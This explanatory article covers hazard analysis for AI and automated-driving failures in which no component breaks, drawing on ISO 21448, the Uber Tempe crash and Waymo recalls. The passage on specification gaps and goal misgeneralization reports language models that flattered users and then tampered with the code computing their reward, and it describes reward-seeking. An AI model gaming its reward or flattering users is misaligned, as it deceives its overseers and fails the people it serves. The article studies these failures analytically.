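# Hazard analysis for AI failures that arise with no component fault

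## Failures in which nothing breaks, and the terms used to analyse them

A technical system can cause harm while every part works as designed. For example, a car may have a forward-facing camera and software that brakes for pedestrians. If a connector corrodes and the camera sends a black picture, a part has broken, and a mechanic can find and replace it. But if the car drives towards a low evening sun, glare can wash out the picture until a pedestrian ahead is barely visible in it. The car then does not brake, although the lens, chip and software all perform to their data sheets, and a mechanic who inspects it afterwards will find nothing to repair.

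Such failures matter most in machines that must interpret their surroundings, especially those that use machine learning, where developers train a program on examples instead of writing out its rules. AI researchers have other names for failures related to the glare case, in which a program earns a high score in a way its designers did not want, or learns a goal in training that turns out to be wrong in new situations. The car industry has had a full international standard for fault-free hazards, ISO 21448, since 2022. How far its methods apply to other AI systems depends first on whether the two fields' terms describe the same things.

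### What a list of broken parts leaves out

Hazard analysis identifies how a system could cause harm, ideally before it does, and what would prevent it. Two long-established methods focus on failures. In failure modes and effects analysis, described in Citizendium's *Failure (engineering)*, the analyst lists the ways each component can fail and traces the probable effects up to the performance of the whole system. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from the accident and works down through the events that could cause it, alone or in combination, until reaching events simple enough to be assigned a probability, such as a valve sticking.

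Both methods work well for the corroded connector. For the glare case, an analyst of failure modes would list the ways the camera could fail: no picture, frozen picture, late picture, wrong colours. The list would not include an accurate picture of a scene in which nobody could make out the pedestrian, because a camera that delivers such a picture has not failed. A fault tree could include the glare, since an analyst can write any event into it. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar cause tree to connect a driving hazard to a hidden flaw in what the perception software had learned. But an analyst who fills in a fault tree by asking what could break will never write down "low sun".

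In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, analysts model the controllers, sensors, people and surroundings together and look for control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances. *Misbehaviours*, a page of guidance from the open-source software foundation Eclipse, recommends STPA because it leads analysts to consider what can go wrong when a system behaves exactly as specified.

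### How two car standards divide the work

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes separate standards for the two situations. The older one, ISO 26262, covers functional safety. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) limits the series to hazards caused by malfunctions in safety-related electrical and electronic systems. The malfunction may come from a random hardware failure, such as a chip that wears out, or from a systematic one, such as a coding error present in every copy of the product. FAME's *Fault* (2025), part of a European taxonomy of automated driving, uses the standard's definition of a fault as "an abnormal condition that can cause a failure". A component fault, more narrowly, is a part's departure from its own specification.

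The first edition of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2011) expressly excluded the nominal performance of electronic systems from that scope, naming adaptive cruise control as one example. Engineers who follow the standard assume the specified function is safe and look for deviations from it, so someone else has to assess whether a car that meets its specification is safe.

ISO 21448 calls that job the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. ISO (2022) defines it as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that result from "functional insufficiencies", meaning shortcomings in the specification or in achievable performance that can contribute to harm even when nothing is faulty. The standard applies to functions that depend on complex sensors and algorithms to assess the situation around the car, including emergency braking and driving automation at levels 1 to 5. It covers foreseeable misuse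 by drivers, but not faults, cyberattacks, deliberate abuse or the direct dangers of a technology, such as eye damage from a laser beam.

The boundary between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 is partly a convention. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, but keeps the two separate because their countermeasures differ. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on error models for driving automation, adds the practical reason that ISO 26262 does not yet cover the insufficiencies of AI components well enough, while ISO 21448 explicitly includes them.

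Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm illustrate the division with a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but only on divided highways with clear lane markings. The hazard is that the perception software wrongly judges that a road meets those conditions and the feature switches on. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by severity (S0 to S3), by exposure, meaning how often the situation comes up (E1 to E4), and by controllability (C0 to C3). The combination gives either a safety integrity level from A to D or the grade QM, which leaves the hazard to ordinary quality management. The Qualcomm team rated this hazard QM because the driver remains responsible for the car.

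They then analysed the same feature under ISO 21448. The rating was S2 (severe injuries that people would probably survive) and C2 (a situation that drivers can normally control). ISO 26262 rates that pair QM only when exposure is low, but the first screening in ISO 21448 leaves exposure out. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that engineers may drop a behaviour from the process only if each hazard it leads to is either harmless or controllable in general. The hazard here was neither, so the team had to assess the remaining risk of a feature that had passed the fault analysis. The team assumed for illustration that this risk was too high and did not measure it, so the example shows how the procedures differ but not how dangerous such features are.

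### From insufficiency to harm

ISO distinguishes two kinds of functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. One of ISO's examples is an adaptive cruise control that drives too close to the car in front because its specification of following distance is incomplete. Another is an uncommon road sign missing from the specification. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit that prevents a fault-free system from meeting a correct specification, such as a sensor's maximum range or a brake's maximum force.

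The glare case could be a performance insufficiency or a specification insufficiency. It is the first if the specification required the car to detect pedestrians against a low sun and the camera cannot do so, and the second if no one wrote a requirement about the sun. An investigator may well find both.

An insufficiency can sit in a car for years and do nothing. ISO's causal model needs a second ingredient, and in outline it runs:

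functional insufficiency + triggering condition → hazardous behaviour → hazard → harm

A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that activates the insufficiency and starts a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. ISO defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes over time, with the actions and events that connect them. Here the trigger is the low sun ahead, perhaps together with a wet road that reflects it. Conditions can also build up gradually. When the insufficiency belongs to a single element of the car, ISO calls its immediate result an output insufficiency. In this case, the list of detected objects lacks a pedestrian. Hazardous behaviour always belongs to the whole system, so the missed detection alone does not qualify. A radar might have picked up the pedestrian anyway. The car as a whole fails to brake only if nothing compensates, and even then harm requires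 that someone is in the way and that nobody regains control in time. ISO classes those last two circumstances as contributing factors, not as sources of the harm.

Drivers can contribute to an accident in two ways. Switching on a highway function in a city is what ISO calls direct misuse, and it can itself be the triggering condition. Falling asleep while a partly automated car steers is indirect misuse. It does not cause the car to steer wrongly, but it leaves no one to correct the car if it does. ISO works through a case in which a second camera watches the driver. For harm to occur, one condition has to make the car take a wrong path, the driver has to be inattentive, and another condition has to keep the monitoring camera from detecting the inattention. This case involves two separate insufficiencies, each with its own trigger, so an analysis that stops at the first will give an incomplete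 account of how the accident could happen.

### Known and unknown scenarios

Developers will know some of the scenarios in which their system behaves hazardously and not others. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, give the four areas into which ISO 21448 sorts scenarios, with their usual numbers:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
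|---|---|---|
| Known to the developers | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown to the developers | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to reduce the risk from areas 2 and 3. A redesign can move a scenario from area 2 to area 1, for instance by using a new camera that copes with glare. Area 3 holds the unknown unsafe scenarios, which are situations its developers have not identified in which the system would behave hazardously. Testing identifies some of them. No one can list the rest, so engineers try to put a statistical upper limit on the risk they pose, based on how often hazardous behaviour occurs over long periods of driving.

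The scenarios to consider come mainly from the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is designed to operate, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. ISO notes that "designed" here means "specified", so the domain is a written document and can have gaps.

Betschinske and colleagues lay out the work clause by clause as a loop. Engineers specify and design the function. From the specification they identify hazardous behaviours, evaluate the risk and set an acceptance criterion, the rate or level of harm below which they judge the residual risk (the risk that remains after safety measures are applied) reasonable. The criterion might be one accident in a given number of kilometres, based on traffic statistics. Next they search for functional insufficiencies and the conditions that would trigger them, using procedures such as STPA. If the result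 is not acceptable, they modify the function by improving a component, narrowing the conditions of use or handing control to the driver, then revise the specification and start again. If it is acceptable, they plan their tests, run them on the known scenarios, and search for unknown ones on real roads and with fleets of cars over long periods. A review of all the evidence leads to a recommendation on release. After release, engineers monitor cars in the field and check, among other things, whether they estimated the residual risk correctly.

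Much of this is measurement, but the threshold for unreasonable risk is a social judgement. ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk that people judge unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", and leaves the numerical threshold to those who apply the standard and to the law.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for parts that learn from data. It adds a model of how errors arise in AI systems, guidance on training data and a method for arguing that a vehicle's AI elements are safe. It leaves hazard analysis for the whole vehicle to the other two standards.

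The approach is still developing and has begun to spread beyond road vehicles. The second edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* entered the working-draft stage on July 3, 2026, with its scope unchanged. An ISO committee is also reviewing a draft of *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*, which applies the same principles to automated earth-moving machines.

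### Specification gaps and goal misgeneralization

Developers convey what they want from an AI system through instructions, examples, constraints and reward functions, which are formulas that score the system's behaviour during training. A specification gap exists where these requirements omit or misstate what people want. For example, a traveller asks an assistant for the cheapest flight to Rome and gets a ticket with three changes and a night in an airport. The assistant did everything it was asked to do, but the traveller had not thought to say that they wanted a proper night's sleep. AI researchers often call the resulting behaviour specification gaming, or describe the problem as goal misspecification, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines as training on an objective that does not accurately capture our intentions or values.

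*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that incompleteness alone does not make a specification unsafe, because safety also depends on the task, the surroundings and the actions open to the system. Under a similar ISO rule for cars, engineers call an insufficiency of specification "potential" until they have established that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to catch foreseeable misuse.

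In goal misgeneralization, the requirement may be sound, but the system learns a different goal that earned the same reward during training. Suppose a dog gets a biscuit only for fetching the newspaper, which lies by the gate every morning. Over hundreds of mornings, "fetch the newspaper" and "fetch what lies by the gate" earn exactly the same biscuits, and the dog learns the second. When the paper lands on the lawn one day, the dog runs to the gate and brings back a dropped glove.

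*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the term in its title as a failure in which a learned program competently pursues an undesired goal that led to good performance in training but leads to bad performance in new situations. The paper stresses that this can happen even when the specification is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which reported the first experiments on the phenomenon, distinguishes it from ordinary capability failures, in which a system meets something unfamiliar and fails to act competently.

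A specification gap can be mapped onto what ISO 21448 calls an insufficiency of specification, since in both cases someone left out a requirement or got it wrong. Goal misgeneralization does not fit neatly into either of the standard's two kinds of insufficiency. It does have something like a triggering condition, which is any circumstance where the learned goal and the intended one would lead to different actions, such as a newspaper on the lawn.

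Some researchers would not accept that goal misgeneralization needs its own category. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, traces all misalignment to the specification, which is incorrect in specification gaming and underspecified in goal misgeneralization. On this view, the dog's owner did leave out mornings when the paper was somewhere else. ISO 21448 gives this reading some support, because it counts gaps in derived requirements as insufficiencies of specification, and "vary where the paper lies" could be one of those requirements. But the owner would have to know in advance that the gate would matter. An analyst can redescribe almost any failure of a learned system afterwards as a missing requirement on its training, and a category that broad gives little help in finding the next failure.

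The alternative is to call goal misgeneralization a performance insufficiency. Shah and colleagues describe it as a robustness failure of learning algorithms, and Patel and colleagues list poor generalization among the limits of machine learning that lead to performance insufficiencies in cars. But ISO defines a performance insufficiency as a limitation of technical capability, and the usual fix for that is more capability. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why this fix can make the problem worse. A system might plan with two learned models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that estimates how good those results are. Better predictions reduce clumsy mistakes, but they also make the system more effective at reaching the wrong goal if its estimates of what is good are biased. The classification matters in practice mainly because an engineer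 who treats the problem as a performance insufficiency may choose a repair that makes it worse.

ISO 21448 uses "intended functionality" to mean the specified functionality, whereas AI researchers mostly use "intended" for what the designers want, whether or not the specification captures it. A system with a gap in its specification can therefore deliver its intended functionality in ISO's sense while pursuing an unintended goal in the AI researchers' sense.

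The two AI failures can also occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* allows that developers may specify a goal imperfectly and that the goal may then also generalize badly. The Google DeepMind paper cites an experiment in which language models, after training that allowed minor gaming such as flattering the user, occasionally went on to tamper with the code that computed their reward. Reward-seeking is a related pattern in which a model chooses actions because it expects its grader, the person or program that scores its work, to rate them well, and not because users or developers want them. A grader that scores the wrong things can encourage reward-seeking, but so can an accurate one, because pleasing the grader and doing the task then coincide throughout training, as the newspaper and the gate did.

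ISO's vocabulary is harder to apply to an open-ended agent, an AI system that chooses its own steps and tools across tasks and surroundings not listed in advance. ISO 21448 does cover Level 5 automation, for which ISO gives the operational design domain as "unlimited". But a Level 5 car still only drives, and engineers can list what driving consists of: steering, braking, accelerating, signalling and watching the road. Nobody has a comparable list for an agent that writes and runs its own programs on a company's computers.

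## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: how triggering conditions are found

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was 49 and was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's self-driving division had added a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), eight radars and eleven cameras. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

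The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The driving system had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have contributed to the crash. The road was dry and had working street lights. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and the car still hit her at 39 mph.

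### The last six seconds

Uber's software classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of that class and the object's earlier positions. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classified as "other" and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored its earlier positions.

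| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | Drove at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as in all later rows) | Standing still | Kept its speed |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | Kept its speed |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Kept its speed |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between the two paths above | Kept its speed |
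| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | Kept its speed |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | Kept its speed |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way | Planned to steer around her, while slowing slightly for a planned turn |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way | Began a one-second delay before any emergency braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way | Sounded an alarm and began a gentle slowdown |
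| 0.02 | | | Operator took the steering wheel |

Herzberg was walking from left to right, towards the car's lane. Her successive positions would have shown this, but the software discarded them each time it reclassified her. When it kept one classification long enough to build a new history, it predicted that she would follow the left lane like other traffic.

The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. It defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it delayed braking for one second to check whether the hazard was real and to give the operator time to act. It did not alert her when the delay began. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the software braked up to its limits only if that would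 prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, even if braking harder would have softened the impact.

The delay probably made less difference than the wrong predictions, even though it looks like the worst of these decisions. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which is longer than the time that remained before impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that removing the delay while keeping the other limits would have lowered the impact speed by about 5 mph.

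The operator was looking down for about five of the last six seconds, towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start a response that prevented the crash.

### Specification gaps, performance insufficiencies and human oversight

The clearest specification gap is that the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were at a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing elsewhere from a person's observed movement, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg. Ignoring an object's history after a change of class was also a specification gap, as were the braking rules, because in both cases the software worked as designed.

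Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no rule for which system took priority. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensor performance.

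The unstable classification is harder to categorize. At one point the NTSB attributes it to a design that made no provision for jaywalkers, which would make it another specification gap. Elsewhere it notes that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system, which would make it a performance insufficiency. The second reading seems to fit the recordings better, because the assigned class kept changing while the rules stayed the same. The braking delay combines both kinds of problem, because Uber specified it to make up for a technical weakness, the system's tendency to raise false alarms.

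The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as GM's affiliate Cruise, used two. Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos.

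The operator's distraction resembles what ISO 21448 calls indirect misuse. She was also the main safeguard in Uber's emergency design. Research had long shown that people are poor at watching for failures in a machine that rarely fails, so her lapse was foreseeable and belonged in the hazard analysis along with the sensors.

### Two directions of search

Hazardous behaviour needs both an insufficiency and a triggering condition, so an analyst can start from either and look for the other.

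Suppose the analyst knows that the software discards an object's past positions when it reclassifies the object. The analyst first asks what could cause a reclassification. Possible causes include objects that look like two classes at once, such as a person with a bicycle or a pram, and objects so far away that few laser points hit them. The analyst then asks when losing the history would be dangerous. The loss does little harm if the object is parked, but it matters a great deal if the object is moving across the car's path. From these answers, the analyst can identify a person pushing a bicycle across the road as a triggering condition.

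Analysts can also work in the other direction, starting from a road situation, such as a person crossing between junctions at night, and following it through the system. Would the sensors detect the person? How would the software classify the person, and would that classification stay the same? What path would it predict for them? If it detected the danger late, how hard would the car brake? If the car did not brake, would the operator be watching? Analysts can answer some of these questions from the design documents and others on a test track.

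Analysts use guide words to find failures beyond those that come to mind first. They apply these short prompts, such as "no", "late", "less" and "other than", to every function in turn. The technique comes from hazard and operability studies, which chemical engineers developed for process plants. For the function "predict the path of an object", three of these words lead to failures that happened in Tempe: an object has no predicted path ("no"), someone crossing the lane is predicted to move along it ("other than"), and a correct prediction comes too late to help ("late").

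For the function "brake in an emergency", the prompts include braking too late, braking too weakly and braking when there is no emergency. Uber had added the one-second delay to address the last of these. An analyst going through the whole list would also have had to ask how the delay affects braking in a real emergency.

A short table for Tempe might look like this:

| Insufficiency | Trigger | Behaviour | Measure |
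|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians away from crosswalks have no crossing goal | A person crosses between junctions | The software predicts no crossing, and the car keeps its speed | Make crossing a possible goal anywhere |
| The software ignores earlier positions after a change of class | An object that is hard to classify moves across the road | The software predicts that it will stand still or follow its lane | Keep the positions when the class changes |
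| Emergency braking waits one second and never serves only to soften an impact | The software recognises a real hazard very late | The car hardly slows before impact | Remove the delay, brake even if a collision is unavoidable, and keep the Volvo's own system on |
| One operator, with no live check on attention | A long drive on which little happens | Nobody takes over | Use two operators and a camera that alerts them when the driver looks away |

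Uber made all of these changes before it returned to public roads in December 2018. It also simulated the crash with its September 2018 software. According to Uber, that version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path and braked in time to avoid her.

### A complete search for a highway system

Researchers at the US Department of Transportation published a much longer search for triggering conditions in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020). They followed the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448 and analysed only lane keeping and lane changing in a generic Level 3 system, which drives itself on certain highways but needs a driver who can take over when asked.

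The analysts first described the system in detail, including the known limits of its sensors and algorithms. They then combined a hazard and operability study with System-Theoretic Process Analysis and found four hazards for the whole vehicle: leaving the lane or road, changing into an occupied space, stopping a lane change halfway, and interfering with a more important safety system. They derived five safety goals from these hazards and searched for conditions that could lead to the hazards. They found 59 possible triggers related to system limits and 22 related to foreseeable driver misuse, and produced 126 example measures.

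Becker and colleagues compiled 210 variables in 41 subcategories to help them think of road situations. Many came from the codes that US officials use to record fatal crashes. The code for erratic driving led to a trigger that a sensor engineer might not have thought of. Where lane markings are missing, the system may follow the car ahead, and if that car swerves, the system may swerve too. The suggested measure is to check the leading car's path against fixed landmarks. Another code drew attention to crosswinds, which a camera cannot see, and the suggested measure is to compare the planned path with the path the car actually takes.

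The variables fall into four groups: 31 describe lasting features of a region, 45 describe lasting features of a particular place, 84 describe temporary conditions of normal driving, and 50 describe unusual events. The Tempe crash involved variables from all four. The road was urban, with a 45 mph limit. At the crash site, decorative brickwork on the median looked like a path, although there was no crosswalk. It was dark, and a person was crossing where signs prohibited it. The researchers also recommend considering a variable's "negative case" where relevant. For "pedestrians permitted in road", the negative case is a road where pedestrians are prohibited, and an analyst can then ask what happens if one enters it anyway.

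Becker and colleagues ran no tests or simulations, so their counts measure how many ideas the method produced, not how dangerous each trigger is or how many triggers they missed. Crash records are also a biased source, because they mostly describe what goes wrong for human drivers. A human driver, for example, would not forget where Herzberg had been a second earlier just because she now looked more like a cyclist.

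Combinations of variables are a further difficulty, because 210 variables form 21,945 pairs and about 1.5 million sets of three. Many of these make no sense, but no group of experts could discuss the rest one by one.

### Generating scenarios with AI agents

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, tried to automate part of the search with two language models on a laptop. The system they tested was a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in a circular room, in order and without hitting obstacles. It had learned by trial and error over 15 million randomly generated training scenarios.

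One model writes a layout of tiles and obstacles, the other criticises it, and the first revises it. A simulator then runs the robot through the layout 50 times. If the robot succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, collides more than 24 times in total or reaches fewer than 75% of the tiles on average, the program prompts for similar layouts. Otherwise it prompts for layouts that differ from recent ones.

Hodge and colleagues generated 512 layouts in this way and 512 with each of two random methods, and ran each layout 50 times, for 25,600 runs per method. The robot failed and collided more often on the language models' layouts. In the worst one, which had obstacles packed around the starting point, the robot collided 89 times over 50 runs, ran out of time in 15 and went to a wrong tile in 7. The researchers grouped the hardest layouts by their written descriptions to identify triggering conditions.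 One was the crowded start, where the robot's route planning could freeze or go back and forth. Another was a tile so closely surrounded that the robot had to reverse, although it had no rear-facing sensor.

The comparison with random layouts is weaker than it looks because some of the extra failures may be due to fuller rooms. The language models usually chose ten obstacles and twenty tiles, the most the rules allowed, while the random methods used between one and ten obstacles or between five and ten, depending on the method. A random method that always used ten obstacles and twenty tiles would have shown how much the models' choice of positions added. Some of the models' layouts also had more than ten obstacles, which put them outside the conditions the robot was supposed to handle.

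The models also covered less of the room than the random methods and tended to repeat patterns such as lines, arcs and circles. The researchers therefore recommend combining the two approaches. So far, every obstacle in their scenarios stands still, so the method cannot yet produce a scenario in which a pedestrian walks into a car's path.

### Does a test result hold under a new trigger?

Once analysts have identified rain as a possible trigger, they need to know whether test results from clear weather still apply. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied this for software that detects cars in lidar data. Their detector consists of four separately trained neural networks. The system rejects a detection if the networks' disagreement about the car's location, or their uncertainty about its existence, exceeds a threshold.

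The target was for wrong detections to make up no more than 1% of accepted detections, averaged over frames (single lidar scans). Patel and Jung also tried stricter limits of 0.1% and 0.01% and, for exploration, looser ones of 5% and 10%. They chose a threshold under one condition and applied it unchanged under another, switching between near and far objects, between clear weather and rain, or between two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, each with its own trained detector. A statistical test then classified each result as meeting the target, missing it, or inconclusive.

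With every frame counted as independent evidence, 168 of 240 outcomes were decisive. At the 1% limit, only one kind of threshold moved from nuScenes to KITTI consistently missed the target. Thresholds moved into rain or to far objects consistently missed it only at looser limits. But transferred thresholds that met the 1% limit kept at most 29% of the correct detections, so the system avoided false detections largely by discarding correct ones. Uber's braking delay involved a similar trade, since it reduced false alarms but slowed the response to real emergencies.

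AUROC, a standard measure of detector quality, did not reveal the problem in rain. It measures how well the uncertainty score separates correct detections from wrong ones. For one threshold chosen at the 10% limit, the share of wrong detections rose from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain, while AUROC rose slightly from 0.844 to 0.856. Rain may not have caused the increase in wrong detections, because the rainy recordings also came from different places with different traffic.

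However, frames are not independent, because consecutive annotated frames in nuScenes are half a second apart and show mostly the same cars. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead of frames, only 5 of the 240 outcomes were decisive, all at the loosest limit.

The reason is a simple piece of arithmetic. If a share α of recordings contains an error, the chance that n independent recordings are all free of errors is (1 − α)ⁿ. To show that the share is no higher than α, with a probability of at most δ of being wrong, this chance must be no larger than δ, which gives

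n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For a 1% limit, analysts need at least 299 error-free recordings of each condition to choose a threshold (δ = 5%) and another 368 to test it (δ = 2.5%). They need more if any recording contains an error. The study used a part of nuScenes with 150 recordings, 24 of which show rain in daylight. So even a common trigger such as rain can be much easier to identify than to test.

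### What hindsight makes look easy

Jaywalkers were a foreseeable hazard before the crash. Uber trained its operators to expect them, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met them during tests. Anyone who had asked how the path prediction would treat a person crossing between junctions could have found the gap in the design. But Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan, so nobody was specifically responsible for asking. ISO had not yet published its guidance, and the first version, released in 2019, covered only automation at Levels 1 and 2. However, hazard and operability studies and System-Theoretic Process Analysis were both available before the crash.

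The combination of unstable classes and lost history would have been harder to find. Ignoring a misidentified object's old positions may have seemed sensible, and occasional changes of class are normal in a system under development. An analyst would see the danger only by considering both together, for an object that is crossing the road. The Tempe table above has four rows because the crash had already shown which conditions mattered. In 2017, an analyst would have had to pick them out of a list that might have been as long as the highway study's 81 triggers.

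Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, and in none had a test car hit a pedestrian. The stretch of road where Herzberg died had no recorded pedestrian injuries in the previous ten years. Engineers who ranked hazards by this record might well have worried more about needless braking than about missed pedestrians. Uber's fleet had also driven the route about 50,000 times, but the only runs that provided evidence about this hazard were those in which someone crossed in front of the car in a way that confused the software. The NTSB does not say how many of those there were.

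The new software's success in Uber's simulation after the crash shows that the problems were fixable, but not that a search would have found them, because the engineers who wrote the software knew what had happened. Uber reported that removing the braking delay had not led to more false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. Its experience therefore did not show whether the car could have managed without the delay at the 45 mph it was allowed to drive in Tempe.

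## Waymo's recalls over school buses, flooded roads and closed lanes

In the Tempe crash, Uber's software never classified the person in front of the car as a pedestrian. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis did recognise stopped school buses, and slowed or stopped for them as the law requires. They then drove past while the buses still had their stop arms out, because two sensible rules called for opposite actions.

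Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, recalled its software in December 2025. Its recalls in 2026 concerned flooded roads, freeway construction zones, closed freeway lanes and police officers directing traffic. Waymo owns the affected cars, so it carries out a recall by updating their software or limiting where they may drive, and reports the change to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

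### How two sensible rules led to an illegal manoeuvre

Waymo explained the mechanism in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). One rule made the car stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. Another made the car move off to make room if the software determined that it was holding up a "priority vehicle", such as a public bus or school bus. Sometimes, after a car had stopped for a school bus, the software determined that it might be impeding that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on under the second rule.

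Waymo had built the second rule into its software long before anyone saw this behaviour. It began with the August 20, 2025 release, which introduced a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software began to classify Waymo cars waiting at school buses as being in the way. The filing does not describe how the predictions changed. Perhaps the new method predicted that waiting buses would pull out sooner than the old method had predicted.

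An incident in Atlanta on September 22 suggests how a car could reach that conclusion. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street on the right side of a bus that was letting students off. It stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove away along its left side, past the extended stop arm. A car stopped near the front corner of a bus would be in the way if the bus were about to leave. Waymo's filing does not mention Atlanta, but it dates the first known case of the behaviour to the same day.

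An analyst can look for such conflicts by taking one command, here "move off", and working out what the rules require in each combination of circumstances:

| | The car does not seem to be blocking a priority vehicle | The car seems to be blocking one |
|---|---|---|
| No school bus is loading | Ordinary traffic rules apply | Move off |
| A school bus is loading | Stay | One rule requires the car to stay and the other requires it to move off |

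Engineers who test each rule separately will cover the top right and bottom left cells, where the car does the right thing. The bottom right cell is the dangerous one, and it can occur because the car acts on what its software has determined, which may be false. The word "seems" in the table is therefore essential. Analysts who describe only the real situation on the road will miss the conflict. They might cross the cell out as impossible, because a bus that is loading children is not trying to go anywhere, so no car can be blocking it.

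Comparing every pair of rules soon becomes impractical, as does comparing every pair of road conditions. System-Theoretic Process Analysis reduces the work because a car can carry out only a few commands, and an analyst would consider "moving off beside a loading school bus" early on. The analyst would then have to ask what could cause the car to do it and check every rule that can produce that command.

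The rule about priority vehicles could also be called incorrect, because it lacked an exception for loading school buses. In ISO's terms, the failure is an insufficiency of specification whether it is described as a conflict between two correct rules or as a missing exception, but the two descriptions lead people to search differently. Someone looking for a missing exception has to think of it while reading a rule that looks complete, whereas someone comparing the rules with each other will find it without having to think of it first.

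After Waymo's fix, a car no longer gives moving out of the way priority over staying still for a school bus. That order seems right in almost any situation, but the same will not be true for every pair of rules. In June 2026 Waymo recalled its software over a second conflict of priorities, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Some cars had driven between cones into freeway lanes under construction, because the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway or did not recognise the construction zone. Waymo again raised the priority of one rule over another. But if a lorry jackknifes ahead and the coned-off lane is empty, a rule against ever entering closed lanes would keep the car out of what may be the safest place to go. A new order of priority is a new piece of specification and needs its own search for triggering conditions.

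### What earlier mileage could not show

Waymo found and corrected the problem within about two months of the first known case:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | Waymo completes the release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Most of the fleet receives it |
| September 22 | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on before the stop arm folds in (the first known case) |
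| September 25 to November 14 | Cars receive 12 traffic citations that Waymo later links to the behaviour |
| October | Waymo's engineers investigate a rise in illegal passing and identify the cause |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation after media reports about Atlanta |
| October 30 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides not to wait for the next regular release |
| November 5 to 17 | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
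| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 driving systems |

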